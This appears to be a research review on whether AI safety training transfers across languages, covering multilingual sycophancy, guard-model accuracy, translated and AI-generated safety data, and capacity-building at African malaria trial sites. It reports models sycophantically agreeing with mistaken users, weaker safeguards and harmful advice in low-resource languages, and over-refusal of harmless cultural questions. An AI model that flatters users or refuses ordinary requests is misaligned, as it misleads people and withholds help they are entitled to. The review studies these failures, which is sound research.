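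"Cost" is also a slightly misleading name. A score of 50% would mean that the judge had no preference overall, so at 38.6% the judge still preferred the safety-trained Gemma 3 in Thai more often than not. Removing the safeguards may have made the copies worse in other ways. The comparison between languages is more trustworthy than the raw score, and the researchers tested it in several ways:

- On 300 ordinary requests that had nothing to do with safety, the average extra cost fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5. Most of the effect therefore appears only when a question sounds dangerous.
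- When they compared only answers of similar length, the extra cost fell by about 30% but did not disappear.
- Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, one for each language, checked about 100 comparisons apiece. When both the person and the AI judge had a preference, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time.

GPT-4o translated the questions. Native speakers found the Korean and Chinese versions faithful, but nobody checked the Arabic, Vietnamese or Thai versions. Even a faithful translation reflects an English speaker's idea of a sensitive subject. The method also works only on open models. The languages in the main comparison all have far more text available than Hausa or Igbo, so the results provide little evidence about the speakers whom English safety training is most likely to fail.

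Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 instructions, spread evenly over several languages. They then added 20,000 English safety examples to one version and 20,000 ordinary examples to the other. The Safety Cost, which measures lost usefulness, was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. By this measure, English safety training changed the model's answers more in English than in the other four languages on average.

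### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. It is a good test of safety transfer for two reasons. RLHF can cause it, since raters often like answers that agree with them, and a sycophantic model can do harm without receiving a harmful request. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 33 topics in 38 languages. They prepared two replies to each prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which reply the model assigned a higher probability. The model did not have to write anything, so clumsy grammar could not affect the score.

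They sorted the languages into high-resource, low-resource and "zero-shot", a group of five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the usual training data. The figures show how often each model favoured the agreeing reply:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
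| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are almost equally sycophantic in the first two groups of languages. Their developers had specifically prepared them for many of the languages in the second group, such as Hindi and Tamil. Both became much more sycophantic in languages they hadn't been prepared for, and Sarvam-M's rate almost tripled. This suggests that a lab can reduce sycophancy in a particular language by investing in it, but that the benefits may not spread to other languages by themselves.

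Dangerous topics got no more protection than neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was 19.8 points on subjects such as illegal activity and 18.2 points on subjects such as entertainment.

Many of the scores in the last column could come from incomprehension rather than sycophancy, because a model that could not read Lao at all would favour each reply about half the time. Incomprehension is a less likely explanation for the worst cases, where several models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao.

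Shah and colleagues trace the problem partly to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces before the model processes it. Tokenizers designed around English tend to split words in other scripts into many fragments, and models such as Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages with more fragments per word. This is a correlation, although the researchers call it causal evidence. Their measure also counts the fragments between spaces, so it overstates fragmentation in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which have the highest scores but don't normally put spaces between words.

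The six models are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, but differences between languages also appear in leading models. According to hilaryan's newsletter post *One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), Anthropic published research in July 2026 showing that Claude expresses different values in different languages. It tends to challenge the user's assumptions in English and Russian, and to defer to them in Arabic. Some of this difference may suit local manners, but Claude could also be less likely to correct an Arabic speaker's mistaken belief about a medicine.

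### When a poor grasp of the language looks like safety

Most safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests or how often it gives harmful answers. Both counts can be misleading in a language the model handles very poorly.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) translated 10,000 prompts from an English safety dataset into Hausa, with people correcting 3,000 of the translations, and tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 harmful requests. Before any safety training in Hausa, the model's high refusal rate made it look very safe, but almost all its refusals were of poor quality because it could hardly write Hausa. With training, it learned when to refuse more easily than it learned to refuse in fluent Hausa, and no version of the model was best at safety, helpfulness and fluency together.

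Tests in Nigeria's other major languages had the same problem. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the model Aya 101 failed 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba. *AfriGuard* (2026) likewise concludes that counting refusals without checking the quality of the language may overstate safety in African languages.

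A lab that improves its model's Hausa could therefore make it more dangerous for a time, as the model starts to understand harmful requests that it used to misunderstand. Unless someone who reads Hausa checks the answers, the lab will not know whether a low rate of harmful answers is due to effective safeguards or to the model's poor Hausa.

### Where transfer works well

The best evidence for English-only training comes from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026). The study used DPO on 2,889 English examples to retrain two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had removed, then tested them on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages.

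Before the English safety training, the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers 59.4% of the time on average. After the training, the average fell to 2.5%, and the rate in the six languages with fewer resources (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) fell to 3.3%. Adding the other 11 languages to the training did not help the smaller model, whose average was then 3.5%.

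English training worked less well on the 70-billion-parameter model. It cut the average rate of harmful answers from 67.9% to 5.1%, but the rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all 12 languages brought the average down to 0.5% and the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. The 12-language training set was also 12 times as large, so some of the improvement may have come from having more examples.

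These results are good news for a lab in Warsaw or Riga, with some reservations. Removing a model's refusals may leave traces of the original safety training, which would make relearning easier. Every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, so a model could score well by refusing too often. Slovenian, which counts as low-resource in this comparison, has far more digital text than Hausa or Igbo.

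In the versions that developers release, larger models seem to give harmful answers less often. Meta's standard 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in the six high-resource languages and 18.5% in the other six. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 1.6% and 4.4%. In Latvian, the rate fell from 34.6% with the smaller model to 5.6% with the larger one.

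Some commercial models do well even in African languages. In the Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin tests, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was safer than in English, by 7 points and 1 point. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini had the widest gap in Yoruba, where it failed 41% of the time, compared with 18% in English. Both companies train models for a worldwide market, so a developer's size and reach don't guarantee that its safety training will transfer well to other languages.

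Those models are old, and the leading models of 2026 know low-resource languages much better. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores on test questions for four Claude models. The weakest scores 87.0% in Yoruba and 97.0% in Korean, a gap of 10 points, while the strongest scores 98.5% and 99.6%, a gap of about one point. If limited pretraining in a language was the main obstacle to safety training carrying over to it, that obstacle should be much smaller for models like these.

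However, a capable model can still be unsafe, and GPT-4o Mini was capable for its time. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tells users that output quality varies by language and reports tests of multilingual ability. Buyers in Lagos would also need to know how often the model gives harmful answers in Yoruba. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer et al., 2025) found that developers do not routinely list even the languages their models support, and urged them to publish their models' performance in each one.

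Academic research has not filled the gap. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications in 2025 and found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. This gap is in what researchers study, so it could widen even while the models improve. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 of 207 safety studies had meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

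Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that safety training after pretraining cannot work in these languages, because reward models do no better than chance in them. But that figure matches the one from Shen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and machine-translated data, so it is a poor guide to what a larger model could learn from better data in 2026.

### Harms that translated tests miss

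Even if safety training transferred perfectly from English, it would give Hausa speakers only the protection that English speakers have, and some of the dangers Hausa speakers face don't appear in English. Isa Inuwa-Dutse showed this in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025), which tested an open OpenAI model in Hausa. The model recommended toxic local products, presenting them as safe for people, and produced culturally inappropriate content that could amplify hate speech.

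An English test set is unlikely to include questions about those products, so translating it into Hausa would not reveal the problem. The model might refuse every translated question about explosives and still give advice that poisons someone. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests offers little protection in this case, because the user's request is innocent and the harm comes from a false answer.

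Lemofouet and colleagues found this weakness throughout the field. They used software and a Claude model to narrow about 1,500 records to 70, then kept 50 after reading them. Translation was still the main way of building safety tests, although it can change the meaning of a harmful statement and make its safety label wrong. Africa had fewer tests made for its own languages than other multilingual regions did. Many tests also leave out everyday habits of speech, such as switching languages mid-conversation. This is normal in much of Africa, and it weakens some models' safeguards even when the speaker isn't trying to get around them. The review covered only studies published in English, so it may have missed local work on these problems.

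Local knowledge also helps to prevent models from treating harmless requests as dangerous. Lucas and colleagues warn that a model that applies an English speaker's sense of danger may treat an ordinary question about Muslim religious practice as extremism, or a discussion of colonial violence as hate speech. A native speaker would usually spot the error at once, but a translated test would reveal it only if it included such a question.

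Inuwa-Dutse recommends that developers invest in safety data for low-resource languages and red-team their models in those languages before each release. Raters fluent in a language would still miss unsafe advice about local products unless they knew which ones are poisonous.

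## Can AI feedback and translation replace raters in each language?

Finding a Hausa speaker who knows which local products are poisonous takes time, so a lab may hope to do without one. If a model can grade answers in Hausa, or software can translate English judgments into Hausa, labs may soon need very few raters in any language. Labs can try this in four main ways, each of which removes a different part of the raters' work.

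### AI feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, the best-known version of AI feedback, has two stages. In the first, the model answers a provocative prompt, checks its answer for faults against a written principle, and writes a better answer. The lab then trains the model to imitate the better answers. In the second, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and a judging model picks the one that fits the principle better. The lab uses these choices to train a reward model, as it would use raters' comparisons. The lab needs principles, prompts, and a judging model that reads the language well.

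A Singaporean government team used a simpler form of AI feedback for Singlish, a local English creole with Chinese, Malay and Tamil influences. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) started from posts on a local forum and Reddit, because machine translation might miss how people in Singapore mix languages. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic prompts, guided by a few examples and a list of harmful Singlish terms. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 samples, half of them harmless.

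The share of toxic answers to toxic prompts fell from 50.5% to 9.8% after the model learned to imitate the good answers. It fell to 8.7% after further training with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so doesn't need paired comparisons. The overall reduction was 83%, although the researchers describe it as a 99% reduction in toxicity. The final model wrongly refused only 1.0% of harmless prompts.

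Software did all the scoring, and its results conflict. It counted 99.6% of the answers to toxic prompts as refusals and 8.7% as toxic, so nearly all the answers it counted as toxic must also have been counted as refusals. Those refusals may have repeated an insult, or the toxicity classifier may have been wrong. A Singlish speaker could find out by reading a hundred of them.

Training on a stronger model's refusals can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Some of the refusals were ambiguous, and training on the unfiltered set made attacks on the models' safeguards succeed up to 16.6 percentage points more often. Filtering out the ambiguous refusals reduced this effect.

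### Rubric rewards

Models can write the checklists for rubric rewards as well as grade answers against them. Zhang and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote a first checklist for each prompt.
2. Strong models wrote several answers to the prompt. GPT-4.1 compared the two that scored highest on the checklist, worked out what set them apart, and added this to the list. It repeated the step with new pairs.
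3. During training, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked each item as met or unmet, and the weighted share of items met became the reward.

The researchers used at most 5,000 training prompts per field and no raters. In health, the untrained model's answers beat those of a stronger version of the same model 10.8% of the time. Training with the first checklists raised this to 21.7%, and training with the refined ones raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged which answers won, so these figures partly measure how well the model learned to produce answers that GPT-4.1 picks. However, the trained model's score also rose from 0.17 to 0.35 on a separate health test built on experts' criteria.

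The researchers focused on the best answers because RLHF multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), which magnifies mistakes about high-scoring answers. They calculated that a reward that ranks only the top tenth of answers correctly can still train a model almost as well as a perfect reward. By this reasoning, the most valuable judge can tell an excellent answer from a good one, which is harder than spotting a bad one.

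*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied rubrics to the safety of agents that use tools. GPT-5.1 wrote 2,353 tasks, 2,000 of them harmful, and a checklist for each. The checklist items fall into four groups: which tools the agent uses, what it enters into them, what it tells the user, and how helpful it is. Each group's score is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of its items that the agent met, so scores run from −1 when it meets none to 1 when it meets all. The reward is a weighted average of the four group scores. Ordinary programs check every kind of item except whether the agent refused, which a judging model decides.

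These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Risk is the average failure rate on four safety tests, and the last column shows how accurately the model used tools on ordinary tasks.

| Training | Risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| One safe-or-unsafe verdict per answer from a judging model | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| DPO on fixed pairs chosen by rubric score | 37.6% | 60.7% |
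| Rubric scores on the model's latest answers | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The last two rows use the same rubrics, but the fixed pairs went out of date as the model changed. A lab that buys one batch of human comparisons has the same problem. An automatic judge can keep grading new answers throughout training, which may be its biggest advantage over raters. The gains were smaller on two other models, where risk fell from 54.8% to 24.8% and from 37.1% to 28.2%.

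Loye and colleagues also checked the quality of GPT-5.1's checklists by having people revise them for 200 tasks, correcting items that were ambiguous, illogical or too permissive. The revised checklists were generally stricter. Scores from the original and revised checklists differed by 0.11 on average, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1. When GPT-5.1 wrote the checklists five times, the resulting scores varied by a similar amount (0.12).

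The researchers took this as support for using GPT-5.1's checklists unrevised. But the people had started from GPT-5.1's drafts, which would tend to keep their versions close to those drafts. The direction of the difference also matters more than its size, because random variation averages out over thousands of tasks, while training with a checklist that is consistently too lenient makes the model lenient.

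RUBAS did not test whether its rubrics work across languages. A check on which tool an agent used should work equally well for a user who writes in Hausa, but a check that searches the agent's reply for certain phrases would need Hausa phrases. *Verifying the Subjective* (Sha and Zhu, 2026) used checklists in 50 low-resource languages and reports substantial improvements in reasoning and answer quality, especially where ordinary reward models had become much less reliable. This is encouraging, although answers can improve in quality without becoming safer.

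### Translated data

The best-known result on reusing English data comes from *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a large Llama model to translate English training data into Hindi, leaving code, web links and formulas unchanged. A second model scored each translation out of 5 for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format. The researchers kept only translations with full marks, then checked that each question and answer still matched. About half the data remained.

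They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 200,000 English examples plus different amounts of Hindi:

| Hindi examples | Open questions (out of 5) | Conversation (out of 10) | Following instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 3.44 | 44.2% | 30.1% |
| 40,000 filtered | 4.29 | 4.67 | 45.9% | 40.8% |
| 200,000 unfiltered | 4.18 | 4.43 | 43.8% | 43.4% |

The 40,000 filtered examples gave better results on three tests and worse results in maths. Lemofouet and colleagues present this as a result about preference data, but the examples were answers for the model to imitate, and the tests measured general ability rather than safety. When Paul and colleagues added DPO on translated preference comparisons, the filtered data gave slightly worse results on three tests and better results on one, with half as many examples. Filtering therefore saves computing time without much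 loss, but the study provides little evidence on whether translated comparisons make a model safer in Hindi.

Large models also often refuse to translate harmful text, so Paul and colleagues used Google Translate for the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total. These examples mattered most for safety, but the team's judging model rated Google Translate's Hindi as less fluent.

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to adapt safety data to local culture as well as language. They were training a guard model, a separate model that screens users' prompts and a chatbot's answers. Their pipeline has four stages:

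1. A model sorts English safety examples into those tied to a particular culture, such as an ethnic joke, and those that apply anywhere, such as a question about robbing a house.
2. Another model rewrites the culture-specific examples for the target country, changing names, food, festivals and the butt of the joke. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and the researchers drop it if the verdict differs from the original label.
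3. Google Translate puts the examples into the target language.
4. Software translates them back into English, and the researchers drop any whose safety label has changed. Another model screens out bad translations.

The resulting dataset had 386,661 examples in nine languages. The researchers scored guard models by F1, which is high only if a model catches most harmful text and raises few false alarms. A guard trained on English data averaged 64.2 out of 100 across the languages. Plain translation raised this to 81.7, and cultural adaptation raised it to 82.8. Extra examples of attacks and the final filtering brought it to 84.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from simply having training data in the languages.

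Lemofouet and colleagues write that native speakers validate CultureGuard's data, but Joshi and colleagues present the method as needing no human input and mention only a manual check of a small subset, without stating who did it. GPT-4o rated the cultural adaptations 3.74 out of 5, and some texts came back unchanged or with only superficial changes. Because every example starts as an English one and keeps its original theme, the pipeline is also unlikely to produce examples of a danger that the English data lacks. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss new, culture-specific kinds of harm.

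Other teams have found translation less useful. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work Lemofouet and colleagues review, built a content filter for Singapore and found that naively translated data made it worse. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues also argue in *SEA-Guard* that data translated from English often misses regional nuance. Because native annotators are scarce in Southeast Asia, the *SEA-Guard* team uses AI agents to write region-specific examples from scratch.

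### Training that links languages

The fourth substitute uses what a model has already learned in a strong language to correct it in a weak one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, began by measuring how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one:

Gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer

A token is one of the pieces into which the model splits text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap was 1.58 in English. Since e^1.58 is about 4.9, a typical token of the safe answer was almost five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the two were almost equally probable. The languages with small gaps were mostly the ones where the model failed to refuse harmful requests:

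| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Failed to refuse | 9% | 15% | 22% | 50% | 57% | 55% |

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the model to make the gap in the weaker language match the English one. For each pair of answers, the penalty is

(β × Gap in the weaker language − Gap in English)²

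where β is a scaling constant. With β = 1, a Swahili gap of 0.05 incurs a penalty of (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. If training widens the gap to 1.0, the penalty falls to 0.34. A second penalty keeps the model's internal activity on English prompts close to what it was, so that the target stays sound.

The method needs very little data. The researchers took 100 English safety comparisons and put them through Google Translate into six languages, which made 700 pairs in all. They then compared MPO with DPO on the same pairs. The figures show how often Llama 3.1 failed to refuse harmful requests in a separate test:

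| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

In Swahili, DPO barely helped, while MPO cut failures by more than two-thirds with little change in the model's general ability. MPO also handled poor translations better than other methods. Part of the improvement may come from better command of the language rather than safer answers, because the test counted irrelevant answers as failures.

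MPO depends on having a language in which the model is already safe. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the target, the average failure rate rose to 44.5%, and with Bengali to 58.2%, both worse than no training at all. Someone's raters must therefore already have provided feedback in at least one language, though it need not be English. Chinese was a better target than English for Qwen2.5, which was trained heavily in both. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

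*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs even less data. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The method adds a penalty to ordinary safety training when the arrows for the same prompt in different languages point in different directions. If the arrows line up, safety training in one language should affect the others at the same time. The lab has to translate the prompts, but it needs no answers, safe or unsafe, in the weaker languages. Bu and colleagues report better safety in several types of model, with limited effect on general ability.

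Both methods assume that a prompt should get the same response in every language. Zhao and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, but that isn't true for questions on which people's values differ. Neither method can help when the model is also wrong in English, as it may be about a poisonous product sold only in northern Nigeria.

### How accurate AI judges are in different languages

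All four substitutes rely on a model to judge, filter or set the target, so its accuracy in each language limits what they can do. Joshi and colleagues tested several guard models on toxic prompts that people had translated and labelled by hand to capture local kinds of toxicity. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard model | English | French | Hindi | Arabic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (trained in English) | 97.3 | 79.5 | 59.4 | 24.5 | 43.6 |
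| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 71.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 91.6 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| CultureGuard | 96.2 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 84.0 |

The judge in the table with the highest accuracy in English has the lowest in Arabic, so English accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in other languages. Accuracy can differ widely between languages even when the prompts are the same. On another test, Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 96% of harmful prompts in English and only 39% in Thai.

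Training the guard in more languages helps, but the gains shrink. When Joshi and colleagues went from two training languages to four, the average F1 score for judging prompts in 17 languages rose from 79.1 to 84.3. With 12 training languages it was 85.3. The guard also worked in languages it had not been trained on, such as Korean and Czech, but those languages have far more digital text than Hausa.

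Most of these guard models are small, and larger models tend to be better judges. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters and no special training came within a point of CultureGuard's F1 score on prompts. The leading models of 2026 probably do better. For example, GPT-5-mini agreed with native speakers about 90% of the time in the study by Yoon, Park and Ritter.

A lab can also translate an answer into English and have a model judge the translation. Zhao and colleagues cite a test of this approach in which GPT-4's agreement with human labels was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lemofouet and colleagues report that translating first worked better than multilingual classifiers for detecting toxic text in most low-resource languages. However, the model can't detect a harm that was lost in translation.

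### What still needs people

Less work remains for people, but most of it takes more skill. Someone has to decide what the principles or checklists contain. In Singapore, the researchers wrote 21 templates for turning forum posts into prompts. After reviewing the results by hand, they dropped ten of the templates for harmless posts because they led the model to give unsafe answers. Such a review takes a few people a few days, but an error in a template or principle affects every example the software makes from it.

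People also have to check the judge in each language. If a judge is right about 90% of the time, a lab needs around 140 human-labelled answers to measure its accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Checking each of the 12 main categories in NVIDIA's list of harms separately, with three readers per answer, would take about 5,000 verdicts, or 50 days' work for one person at 100 verdicts a day. At the same rate, Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 would keep about 57 people busy for a year. Meta's comparisons covered helpfulness as well as safety, and the lab would have to repeat its check whenever it changed the judge, but checking would still take far less work.

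*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a method that produces multilingual safety training from templates, and its acknowledgements list ten people who reviewed the quality of the multilingual data.

The third job is to find harms that nobody has listed, and random sampling is slow at this. If a dangerous answer appears in one of every thousand conversations, a reader would have to read about 3,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would also have to recognise it. A pharmacist in Kano might find the same problem in an afternoon by asking the chatbot about products that customers bring in. An AI judge is a weak safeguard here because, if it was trained on the same texts as the chatbot, it may well make the same mistake of treating an unsafe product as safe.

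A lab that uses these substitutes well could therefore replace most of its routine human comparisons and keep perhaps a dozen skilled people per language. That makes the methods far more affordable for a small lab, but it doesn't help a lab that can't find those dozen people. The main exception is disputes over values, which require more people. A model can predict how Nigerians divide over an answer about religion, but the lab can only check the prediction by asking Nigerians, and measuring the split on even one question takes close to a hundred of them.

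## How were clinical trial sites built in countries that had few?

Twenty years ago, malaria researchers in Africa had plenty of patients, but few clinics could run a trial that met the international standard, Good Clinical Practice (GCP). An AI lab has much the same problem when it can't find a dozen skilled people who speak a particular language.

Ogutu, Baiden and colleagues (2010) describe how African trial sites started out in *Sustainable development of a GCP-compliant clinical trials platform in Africa*. Most were in ordinary health facilities with no proper rooms for taking consent or for giving and monitoring a study drug, and no system for tracking participants. Researchers therefore did most early studies of artemisinin combinations, a newer type of malaria treatment, in Asia. African children joined trials only after regulators had registered the drugs. As a result, most new malaria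 drugs reached Africa before anyone knew much about how safe or effective they were there.

When a company did test a drug in Africa, it often hired a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for a fee. Ogutu and colleagues write that these firms pressed local scientists hard to meet GCP, recruited the patients they needed and then left. Little remained at the clinic, and the staff the firms had trained had to move on. Most of those making this complaint worked for a programme that offered an alternative, so they were not neutral. But a firm hired for one trial does have little reason to pay for a clinic's next one.

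### The Malaria Clinical Trials Alliance

Their programme was the Malaria Clinical Trials Alliance. INDEPTH, a network of centres that keep population records in developing countries, launched it in 2006 with money from the Gates Foundation. The Alliance took in 16 centres in 10 African countries. All 16 centres already worked with one of two public-private partnerships, the Malaria Vaccine Initiative or the Medicines for Malaria Venture, so the Alliance improved existing sites rather than founding new ones.

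A team visited each centre, listed what it lacked, and found that even supposedly well-established centres needed urgent help to meet Good Clinical Practice (GCP) standards. Each centre then applied for a grant, and the Alliance paid for things that trial budgets seldom cover, such as consent rooms, laboratory equipment and data systems. Senior malaria researchers acted as mentors.

Between 2006 and 2008, 13 of the centres asked for $10.9 million in all, and the Alliance approved $6.1 million. With the X-ray machines it bought centrally, it spent about $7.2 million on buildings and equipment:

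| Item | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Refurbishing clinical areas | 2.00 |
| Laboratory equipment | 1.90 |
| X-ray machines (11) | 1.24 |
| Refurbishing and equipping offices | 1.15 |
| Refurbishing laboratories | 0.68 |
| Equipment for patient care | 0.19 |

That comes to about $550,000 for each of the 13 centres, well below the $2 million an earlier study recommended for bringing a site up to Good Clinical Practice standards. The $550,000 covers upgrading a working centre and excludes training and salaries.

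Buying equipment was slow. The X-ray machines came from the Netherlands, and some took months to arrive because there were few flights and customs clearance took a long time. Import duty on equipment ranged from nothing to 50%, depending on the country. Where there was no local dealer, a technician had to come from another country, and immigration procedures could add months to a repair. For all other equipment, the Alliance let each centre buy through a distributor in its own country or a nearby one, who could also service it.

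The Alliance also trained between 51 and 61 staff a year at its GCP workshops, all of which had more applicants than places. Far fewer earned a professional qualification. After an examination centre opened in Nairobi in 2007, the Alliance helped nine research coordinators, four physician investigators, three auditors and two GCP trainers to qualify. That is 18 people across 16 centres, and a single trial needs several kinds of specialist.

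Within three years the Alliance had brought 13 centres up to Good Clinical Practice standards, and 11 of them became the main sites for a large trial of RTS,S, a malaria vaccine for young children.

Ogutu and colleagues concluded that sites build capacity best when preparing for a particular trial. Centres with vaccine trials made more progress than those that tested only drugs, partly because few new malaria drugs were reaching the later stages of testing. Three centres with no trial under way or planned sent people to the workshops but received no money for buildings, because the Alliance did not want to pay for facilities that would stand idle.

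The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The Alliance scored centres partly on their current projects and trials, so a centre without trials would score lower however good its laboratory was. Centres without trials also received less money. The scores therefore don't show how much of the difference came from having a trial to prepare for and how much from the grants. The argument about idle facilities is still sensible enough without the scores.

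### How the RTS,S sites checked their staff

The malaria vaccine RTS,S was tested in a phase III trial, the large kind that tests whether a product works well enough for approval. The trial involved about 16,000 children at 11 centres in seven countries, according to Mwangoka, Ogutu and colleagues (2013), in *Experience and challenges from clinical trials with malaria vaccines in Africa*. In early results, the vaccine reduced severe malaria by about half in children aged 5 to 17 months and by 37% in infants aged 6 to 12 weeks.

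Those results depended on people who looked at blood through a microscope and counted parasites. This is probably the closest that a trial site comes to the work of a rater, and the sponsors took a good deal of trouble over it. Swysen, Bruls and colleagues (2011), in *Development of standardized laboratory methods and quality processes*, describe the procedure. Two microscopists read every slide independently. A third read it if any of these was true:

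- One reader found parasites and the other found none.
- Both counts were above 400 parasites per microlitre, and the higher was more than twice the lower.
- At least one count was 400 or below, and the higher was more than ten times the lower.

If the two readings were close enough, the result was their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Readings of 1,000 and 1,800 would give about 1,340. Readings of 1,000 and 2,500 would be too far apart and would go to a third reader. If that person counted 2,200, the result would be the geometric mean of the two closest readings, 2,200 and 2,500, which is about 2,350.

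Three times a year, each microscopist also read 20 test slides from a South African institute. Some slides had no parasites, some had very high counts, and some were repeats that tested whether the reader was consistent. The scores determined the microscopist's grade:

| Grade | Species identified correctly | Counts within 25% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 50% |
| Reference | 80% | 40% |
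| Competent | 70% | 30% |

Anyone below "competent" could not read trial slides for four months, and then only after retraining and another test.

A microscopist could be rated competent despite being wrong by more than a quarter on seven slides out of ten. The "true" count was also open to dispute, because it was the median of readings from several laboratories, including those at the trial sites. So a major vaccine trial managed without near-perfect readers by using regular tests, second readings and a written rule for settling disagreements. An AI lab could use all three for questions that have right answers, although a third reader can't settle a difference of values.

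Some laboratories were excellent at the start, while others lacked a reliable power supply. High staff turnover was one reason for choosing automated equipment over methods that needed skilled operators.

Contract Laboratory Services, a contract firm in Johannesburg, did much of the checking. It inspected the laboratories, trained staff, organised outside tests and advised on equipment. The complaint against contract firms doesn't fully fit this one, because it helped to build skills that the centres could keep using. Whether a firm builds such skills may depend mainly on what the sponsor pays it to do.

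Tilahun, Manyazewal and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the potential of Contract Research Organizations in Africa's clinical trials ecosystem* that multinationals still dominate contract research in sub-Saharan Africa. South Africa has about 60 contract research firms, far more than any other African country. Some firms now keep permanent offices or depots in countries such as Kenya and Ghana and use them for one trial after another. Tilahun and colleagues see this as good practice, but much of their information about individual firms comes from the firms' own websites.

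### The European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership

The Alliance worked on one disease and chose the centres itself. The European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership (EDCTP) spread its money more widely and left more of the decisions to African institutions. It awards grants with funding from the European Union and contributions from national bodies such as Britain's Medical Research Council. Expert reviewers assess the applications. Trial grants also pay for training and link experienced institutions with newer ones.

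In 2009 and 2010 the partnership launched four regional networks for research on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, with 64 institutions in 21 countries. Each network had African leaders and chose its own mixture of courses, scholarships and building work. Miiro, Ouwe Missi Oukem-Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *EDCTP regional networks of excellence*, list what they had produced by the end of 2011:

| Network | Institutions | Starting funds | Sites upgraded | Master's and PhD students | Further funds raised |
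|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 7 | €3.0 million | 4 | 14 | €1.2 million |
| East Africa | 34 | €3.5 million | 19 | 24 | €1.4 million |
| Southern Africa | 10 | €2.3 million | 10 | 17 | €20.0 million |
| West Africa | 13 | €3.5 million | 3 | 3 | €1.7 million |

The networks had also given short courses to 966 people and helped 12 researchers to win fellowships.

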